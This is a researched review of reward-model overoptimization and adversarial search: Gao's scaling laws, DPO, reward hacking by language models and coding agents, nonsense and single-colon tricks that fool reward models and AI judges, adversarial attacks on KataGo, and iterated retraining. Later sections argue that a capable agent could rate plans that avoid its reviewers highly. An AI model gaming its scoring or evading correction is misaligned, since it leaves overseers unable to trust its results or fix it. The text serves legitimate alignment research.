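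Reznik and colleagues cite similar experiments on monkeys. In one, Guo and colleagues (2022) altered photographs to control neurons in a part of the brain that helps recognize objects. Those neurons were about as easy to mislead as the units of an adversarially trained network. Some altered pictures of a dog made the neurons respond as if the monkey were looking at a pressure gauge, although people still see a dog.

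These results are only limited evidence about values. Misleading a few neurons doesn't necessarily change what an animal perceives, and people who see a picture for less than a second can't reason about it. But people may also seem more robust than they are, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a brain. Reznik and colleagues mention neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that individual brains may have their own adversarial examples, which remain hidden because experimenters can't easily target one person's visual system.

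If such weaknesses differ from person to person, asking many people would help, because a picture or argument tuned to one person would leave most of the others unaffected. It would help less with weaknesses that people share, such as those in Gaziv's experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the equivalent with neural networks by averaging the answers of twelve digit classifiers. When they designed the attack against all twelve together, the averaged answer was wrong for 91.1% of the altered digits.

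## Language-model rewards under increasing optimization

Reward models test the argument more directly than image classifiers do, because developers train them specifically so that a language model can be optimized against them. But measuring what happens as the optimization gets stronger is expensive, because people have to judge the outputs at every stage. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

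### A reward model in place of people

This stand-in, the gold model, has 6 billion parameters, and its score counts as true value in the experiment. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the better reply in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's replies against each small model and tracked the gold score, which they set to average 0 for the baseline policy.

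Their formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Rank all the baseline's possible replies by proxy score, and let u be a reply's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random reply is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of n replies has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

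The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It assumes that no two replies tie, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats it as an upper bound. For example, if the baseline has only two possible answers, most draws tie and the divergence levels off as n grows.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the baseline. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score well:

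$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the baseline, where its slope becomes infinite.

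The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the baseline's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at n = 1,000, cancelling the whole gain would take about 50 billion samples per prompt, assuming the formula holds that far. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly safe way to use a flawed reward model, mainly because it searches so inefficiently. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

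Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, β fell as the reward model grew, while α stayed about the same. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't.

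The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so they may have missed a trend.

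Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In this experiment, the penalty didn't improve the gold score at any distance from the baseline. It only made the policy stop moving away from the baseline sooner, so its effect on the gold score was the same as ending training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which made the penalized policies look better than they were. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

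"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual decline mainly to extremal failure far from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model would not have produced a decline on its own.

### What the gold score leaves out

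A gold model lets researchers measure overoptimization, but the results don't show the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues published sample replies that a 12-million-parameter reward model selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Replies drawn | Selected reply, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
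| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge, which best-of-10 chose and stronger selection rejected. But the gold model gives its highest score to the pothole, so the strongest search did best by the gold score. This is only one riddle, and results for individual questions were much noisier than the averages, yet it shows how an experiment with a synthetic standard can count a wrong answer as an improvement.

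The gold and proxy models may also make correlated errors, since they all came from the same family of language models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which reward models that shared their initial training made correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same replies, the experiment will underestimate the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also note that people's labels can differ from what they really want.

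### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence allowed, and σ the standard deviation of true value. In their model, the average gain in true value over the baseline satisfies

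$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. Up to constants, the gain grows as the square root of either K or log M, whichever is smaller.

If true values are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of N draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL budget of K is roughly enough to choose the best of e^K responses, which gives the limit σ√(2K). The data impose a separate limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of the relevant ones.

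The smaller limit applies, so increasing the KL budget K stops helping once K exceeds roughly log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, that happens at about 5.7 nats, which corresponds to best-of-800 sampling.

The formula levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the data. Aouad and colleagues show that a value model can come close to the limit by scoring each response at its expected true value, given the comparisons. These scores are right on average even for the highest-scoring response, like the adjusted estimates that Smith and Winkler recommend. Optimizing them further therefore does no harm on average, but this is not guaranteed for trained reward models.

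To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

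However, log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. √(log M) was significantly better for the two larger proxies, at least when the labels had no noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The experiment is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. √(log M) increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

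Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the law with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In their mathematical model, they also assume that the true value of one response gives no information about the true value of any other. Marklund and colleagues made the same strong assumption.

### Why true value need not rise and then fall

The rise and fall in Gao's experiment does not happen with every flawed reward model. Wahi gives the simplest exception, a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount. Even if every score were 1,000 points too high, the model would still rank replies by their true value, so best-of-n would always pick the best reply in the sample. The error can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, because the system only compares replies to the same prompt.

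Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible curves. As n grows, true value may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If r(u) is the average true value of replies at position u in the proxy ranking, best-of-n produces an average true value of

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

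As n increases, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking, so the shape of the curve depends on how r(u) behaves near the two ends. If r rises at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, true value rises and then falls as n increases. If r falls at the bottom and rises at the top, true value falls and then rises.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve can turn at most once, and call overoptimization "inevitable" for a broad class of methods. The first claim is correct only if r itself turns at most once. Suppose replies are bad in the bottom half of the ranking, good from there up to the top 1%, bad within the top 1%, and good again in the top 0.01%. A single random reply is good 49% of the time. Best-of-7 raises this to 92%, best-of-300 lowers it to 8%, and best-of-100,000 raises it to more than 99%. A developer therefore can't tell from a rise or decline alone whether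 the curve will reverse with more searching.

Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on labels from a larger "gold" model, adding noise to the labels in some runs. In some runs, the true score showed the familiar rise and fall. In others, the proxy disagreed with the gold model so consistently that the best choice was not to optimize at all. When the true score has a single peak, developers can find the best n from a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores. Reliable true scores for that sample may be expensive, but they are easier to get than true scores for every reply.

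### Optimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on human preferences. The best known is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. For each prompt, let y⁺ be the reply that people preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. DPO minimizes the average of

$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(b\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-b\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

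where π is the policy, π₀ the baseline, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A smaller b lets the policy move further from the baseline. The method uses b log(π/π₀) as a reward, so the policy is in effect its own reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two similar methods. They tested the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the policy moved further from the baseline, its win rate rose and then fell. When the limit on movement was loose, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

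The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. In DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were better in Gao's experiment too, so this result need not conflict with Gao's finding that policy size hardly mattered.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the baseline treats A and B alike, DPO's error is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. The policy could give them 50% each, or it could give them almost nothing and put nearly all the probability on C. The preference data can't distinguish these policies, so training can shift probability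 to replies that nobody has judged. All three methods shifted probability this way in a small artificial task.

Common measures of training progress didn't reveal the problem. Among models of the same size, those that better predicted which reply people preferred didn't write noticeably better summaries.

### What optimized outputs look like

Optimization usually exaggerates features that often accompany good answers. Research cited in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) found that reward models give higher scores to replies that are longer or more heavily formatted. Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker models relied more on length than stronger ones did. Correcting for length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

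*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained by reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work. But of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while the proxy score rose.

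The same thing can happen without changing a model's parameters. Wahi describes a system that rewrote the instructions for a model whose task was to find defects and explain its reasoning. One revision adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the model's defect reports did not change.

A rising overall success rate can also hide a failure that is becoming more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), simulated robots trained on scores from a vision model succeeded at their tasks more often, but they also failed in one specific way more often.

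### Inputs that fool reward models and AI judges

These outputs still resemble reasonable answers, but a less constrained search can find meaningless text, much like the fooling images for classifiers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find nonsense that a reward model scores highly. The main reward model they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

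| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Random nonsense | −3.4 |
| Optimized nonsense, first method | 33.6 |
| Optimized nonsense, second method | 43.8 |

The second method produced 800 nonsense replies, made up of repeated fragments of code and words from several languages, and all of them outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Both methods also worked against a second reward model, though slightly less consistently. Random nonsense scored low, so the reward model doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. High-scoring nonsense is rare, but a search guided by the score can find it, as with the coloured dots that fooled OpenCLIP.

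Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the attack unlike ordinary training. They scrambled the language model's output so that it no longer formed sentences, and they used no KL penalty. Ordinary training starts from a model that writes fluent text and is extremely unlikely to produce such nonsense. The experiment shows that the errors exist and can be enormous, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will reach them.

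Much smaller changes can fool AI judges, language models that developers use to grade answers. Zhang and colleagues review studies in which adding the word "Solution", or even a single colon, led judges to give high marks whether or not the answer was right. In other studies, judges changed their verdicts when researchers swapped the order of the answers or added phrases suggesting that most people agreed with one of them. Empty characters or malformed text can also mislead the models that check answers during reinforcement learning. A language model could easily produce a colon in ordinary training, unlike the scrambled nonsense.

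Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write replies that one reward model scored highly and others did not. The replies were readable, which shows that a search can find a reward model's errors in fluent text too. A developer might notice such errors by comparing several reward models, but only if the models made different errors.

### More capable optimizers

A more capable agent can apply more optimization even if the reward and the number of training steps stay the same, because it can carry out strategies that a weaker agent can't. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by giving agents flawed rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control. They varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training, and how precisely the agents could observe and act. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward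 and lower on the true one.

In some cases the change was abrupt. One task rewarded a high average speed where a side road joins a motorway, although the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with neural networks above a certain size learned to keep cars waiting on the side road so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. Tests on smaller agents would have given little warning, because their scores on the designers' intended goal didn't decline gradually as the networks approached that size.

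Newer evidence from language models is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold. In its test environment, models visibly exploited the reward only when they were above a certain size and could predict what the evaluator would accept. Models trained to follow instructions were better at this prediction than the same models before that training, but safety training sometimes kept them from using the ability to cheat.

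*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then checked their software with hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models did much better on the hidden ones, so the gap between visible and hidden results shrank with capability. It never reached zero. A stronger model is more likely to solve the task properly, so it has less need for shortcuts.

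Training against a score can make a model more likely to exploit the way it is scored. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this and similar work, the original exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The review treats this result as suggestive, but warns against inferring a general effect of model size from such comparisons, because models also differ in their training, instructions and assigned tasks.

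These results are compatible if greater capability makes it easier both to solve a task honestly and to find loopholes. Which effect is stronger may depend on how hard the task is and how easily an agent can exploit the score. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their own models were too weak to do.

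## Correcting the value model while the search runs

In most of these experiments with language models, the reward model stayed fixed while optimization against it grew stronger. Board-game programs also search hard against an imperfect, learned value model, yet they play better the harder they search. The best known is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go. KataGo, a free Go program, uses a similar method.

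In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a Go program, uses a neural network to estimate which moves are plausible in a given position and how likely each player is to win. The estimated chance of winning is its value model. KataGo then searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits.

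### Why more search helps in Go

Suppose the network gives move A an 80% chance of winning when the real chance is 30%, and correctly gives move B 60%. A program that took the higher score would play A. KataGo's search instead looks further into whichever move seems best, so it tries replies to A and scores the positions that follow. If nine of these average 35%, A's estimate falls to the average of all ten scores, 39.5%, and the search switches to B. The moves with the highest scores therefore get the most checking, whereas best-of-n selects the highest-scoring option without checking it further.

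This helps only if the network evaluates the later positions more accurately than it evaluated A. It usually does, because they are closer to the end of the game, where the rules determine who has won.

Training corrects the network as well. David Wu, who created KataGo, described the process in a 2026 interview with the Go website Go Magic. KataGo plays many games against itself, searching before every move, then trains its network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. If the search keeps steering towards a position that the network overrates, that position turns up in the training data, KataGo loses some of those games, and the next version of the network scores the position lower. The correction is slow because each game gives only one result to learn from.

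### Learning without such correction

*Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how errors can build up instead. The system estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum causes an optimizer's curse at every step. Suppose s′ offers two actions, both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning passes this inflated number back to the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. Without discounting, a chain of ten such states gives the first one an average value of 5, although there is no reward anywhere in the chain.

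Hado van Hasselt, a computer scientist, proposed a remedy called *double Q-learning* in 2010. The system keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience, and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it:

$$r+\gamma\,Q_B\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

In the example, whichever action the first set picks, the second set's estimate for it is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages 0. If the actions differ in value, the result tends to be too low, because the first set sometimes picks the worse one. The method can't remove an error that both sets share.

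An agent that acts in the world has a further protection, because it tries the actions it overrates and sees the results. It loses this protection when it must learn from a fixed dataset. For example, a delivery robot might have records that cover speeds up to 2 metres per second, with faster trips always scoring better. A network trained on them may rate 5 metres per second higher still, though the robot would tip over at that speed. A robot that can experiment would fall once and lower the estimate, but one that has only the records never gets this correction, and the maximum in the formula spreads the error to the estimates for earlier states.

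In 2019, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two agents of the same design on identical data from simulated robots, but only one of them chose the actions that generated the data. That agent had tested the actions it overrated. The other had not, and it did much worse. Some later methods lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

KataGo's training corrects errors only in positions that its games reach. Wang and colleagues looked for errors in other positions by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters.

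Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing to KataGo, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

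They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

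Extra search helps so little because the network also overrates many of the positions that follow. In the earlier example, A's estimate would have stayed near 80% if the nine later positions had scored 80% too. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to amateurs, so its wins don't come from playing Go well. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

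Wu, KataGo's developer, attributes the error to a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups. A group is safe from capture if it encloses two empty points, known as eyes. An eye usually doesn't count if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule fails for groups that loop back on themselves. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the attacks, Wu adds that such groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them. Self-play may also hide the error because both sides use the same network, and neither will try to capture the ring if it doesn't recognize that it can.

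### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except when KataGo used almost no search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after much more training, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other used a different network design. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which might make large rings hard to recognize, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often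 ring attacks succeeded.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

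The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. Another adversary got it to give up two stones for a one-stone recapture that a rule against repeating positions then forbade. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer thinks the network had learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters.

Each defence worked well against attacks it had already faced. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat all earlier adversaries, usually more than 95% of the time. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training did make attacks harder.

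The variety of possible rings helps explain why the repairs didn't generalize. Rings can differ in size, the kind of eye they contain, the state of the groups inside and outside, and many other ways that affect who captures whom. Ten such features with three variants each would give 59,049 kinds of ring. KataGo's developer suggests that an adversary finds one or two flaws more or less at random and then has no reason to look for others.

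Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined KataGo's type of network with a transformer and significantly reduced the ring attack's success rate from an average of 70%. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, work on blind spots continued through 2025. In the 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved". People can often understand ring groups after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

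### Retraining reward models

Developers can correct a reward model in a similar way by asking people to judge the outputs that optimization produces, then retraining the reward model and optimizing again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model picked the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a small reward model on these comparisons.

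After one round, strong optimization pushed the gold score below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the baseline, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at that distance. The best method trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the baseline each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

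Some of this gain comes from having more data, which also helped in Gao's experiment. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts were much better than the first one, which had the same amount of data, so it also matters which outputs the judgements cover. Even so, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores widened again when the policy moved far from the outputs the gold model had judged.

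A better reward model didn't always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's language model instead of restarting, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long optimization had made the model's answers less varied, so later training had little variation to learn from.

Developers can also search for errors on purpose, much as adversarial training does for image classifiers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used their model that writes replies on which reward models disagree. If the target reward model rated a reply above the average ordinary one, the reward for writing it was

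$$R_1-\lambda R_2$$

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ a second reward model's score, and λ a number above 1 that puts more weight on the low rating. Human judges confirmed that the resulting reply was worse than an ordinary one in 100% of cases for one leading reward model, 83% for another and 79% for a third. One of the models gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation.

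Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these replies to a reward model's training data, labelling each as worse than an ordinary reply, which required no human labels. After two rounds, their method stopped finding new exploits. Language models trained on the corrected reward model kept improving on the baseline for two to three times as many steps as before, though their best performance in tests with a gold model was only slightly higher. The process took three times the computing power of ordinary training.

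The method can't find errors that both reward models share. That it found no more exploits after two rounds is also weaker evidence that none remain than it may seem, because in the Go experiments, new adversaries that started from a different point beat the defences. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the language models worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar to one another.

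### What correction requires

Correction can keep up with a search only if someone notices each error before it does irreparable harm and fixes it before the search finds the next serious one.

Errors are unusually easy to notice in Go because every game ends in a definite result. Even so, KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its weaknesses. With language models, the judge may share the error. Gao's gold model, for example, gave its highest score to a wrong answer to a riddle.

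KataGo can also lose millions of games without harm. Wolf's best method likewise depended on being able to discard an overoptimized model and return to a saved copy. Restoring an agent's old parameters would not undo a blackout it had caused.

Whether repairs come in time depends partly on how much computing power and human judgement they require. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computing power, and that more efficient ways to find varied attacks could make a full defence possible. For reward models, human judgement may be the slow part, because a search can produce outputs far faster than people can assess them.

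### Whether correction fails for a very capable agent

All three conditions get harder to meet as agents become more capable. A capable agent might find plans whose faults no reviewer understands. It could also do more damage with a single plan and find many errors between repairs.

A strong optimizer might also interfere with the correction. In the surgery example, the flawed value model scores the paperwork plan at 99 and hiring surgeons at 70. If a review would lead the authority to correct the model and hire surgeons instead, the review would lead to a result that the current model scores 29 points lower. An agent that considered plans for avoiding reviews would therefore rate those plans highly, even without a separate goal of self-preservation.

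The size of each increase in optimization may matter more than the agent's final ability. If developers increase optimization a little at a time and retrain the value model after each increase, every new agent starts with a value model corrected on outputs almost as unusual as its own. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about regular reviews supports this, although it assumes that the agent doesn't interfere with the reviews. Small steps may not be enough if behaviour changes abruptly, as it did when Pan's traffic agents passed a certain size.

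KataGo's history is weaker evidence against gradual correction than it first appears. The program kept the ring weakness through years of self-play, but it lost this way regularly only against an opponent trained to exploit it. An agent without an opponent mostly meets the errors that its own search leads to, and retraining corrects those best. The weakness does show that great skill at a task doesn't remove rare errors, which could matter if a change in circumstances made them common.

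People can also judge plans before anyone carries them out, so developers could collect many corrections without a bad plan doing any damage. But this works only if reviewers can predict what an unfamiliar plan would do. A hospital can't test a new policy as exactly as KataGo can test a move by applying the rules of Go.

The argument about interference also depends on what the agent searches over. KataGo's search covers only moves on the board, so it can't produce a plan to prevent retraining, however many visits it uses. An agent that plans actions in the real world could treat its reviewers and future training as part of the problem. If it found a way to stop corrections and nobody noticed in time, developers could no longer repair even the errors they already knew about.

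## Generative models as a restraint on search

Besides correcting a value model's errors, developers can try to keep the search away from them. A *generative model* learns what the examples in a dataset are like and can produce new ones, such as photographs of people who don't exist. It can be used as a *generative prior*, which keeps a search among realistic options. Feature visualization did this crudely for images with hand-made rules. A generative model learns such rules from data, so it might also help where nobody can write the rules down, as with hospital plans.

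### Combining a prior with a score

One method is to add the two together. If p(x) is the probability that the generative model gives to option x, and s(x) is the option's proxy score, the search looks for the x that maximizes

$$\log p(x) + w\,s(x)$$

The weight w sets how much the score counts. Developers of language models use a closely related formula, with the baseline policy as the prior.

Suppose a search for a picture of a starfish compares three images. The table gives each image's log p relative to that of the ordinary photograph, so −10 means the image is about 22,000 times less probable than the photograph.

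| Image | log p | Score | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 10 | Total at w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a starfish | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Starfish with too many arms | −10 | 8 | −2 | 70 | 390 |
| Coloured noise | −1,000 | 40 | −960 | −600 | 1,000 |

The search selects the photograph at low weights, the starfish with extra arms from about w = 3.3, and the noise from about w = 31. The prior makes the noise extremely improbable, but the resulting penalty is fixed at 1,000, while the score's contribution grows with w. The prior excludes the noise at every weight only if it assigns it a probability of exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

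A generative model can restrain the search by limiting it to images the model can produce. The model, called a generator, is a network G that turns a code z (a list of numbers) into an image. The program adjusts z to maximize the score s(G(z)), so it can't select an image that no code produces, however high that image would score. The restraint therefore depends on which images the generator can produce.

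### Drawing what a classifier has learned

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator to search for images that a photograph classifier would score highly. The classifier was a close copy of AlexNet, which was used in the fooling-image experiments. The generator had learned to rebuild photographs from 4,096 numbers that the classifier computes late in its processing. During its training, a second network was trained to distinguish the rebuilt pictures from real photographs, which pushed the generator towards realism. Some of the images the search produced look almost real, such as one of a single table lamp in the centre of the picture.

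Even with the generator, the search could try codes that no photograph would produce, so Nguyen and colleagues confined each number in a code to a range based on real photographs. This improved the images substantially. They also tried many settings and judged by eye which ones gave the best images. They found no correlation between an image's score and how recognizable it was.

A realistic picture might come mostly from the generator and reveal little about the classifier. To check this, the researchers kept the same generator but trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one classifier, swapped the colours for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The search then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for these classes,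 so these properties came from the classifiers. The result also shows that the generator restrained the search only loosely, because it was trained on ordinary photographs but could still draw cut-up objects when they scored higher.

These searches tended to produce the same composition again and again. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, got more variety by adding a learned prior on the codes. They describe each step of such a search as a sum:

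$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y\mid x_t) + \text{noise}$$

The ε₁ term moves x towards more probable images, and the ε₂ term moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class y. Setting ε₁ to zero gives the kind of search that produces fooling images. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on extreme pixel values amounts to a very simple prior, in which images closer to the average are more probable.

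The method doesn't need p(x) itself, only the gradient of its logarithm, which a network trained to remove noise can estimate. If R(x) is the cleaned-up version of x and σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

Many of the resulting images were nearly photographic. But when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, some searches still ended in unrecognizable images with high scores. Searches for "people" and "giraffe", neither of which was a category in the generator's training data, gave poor images.

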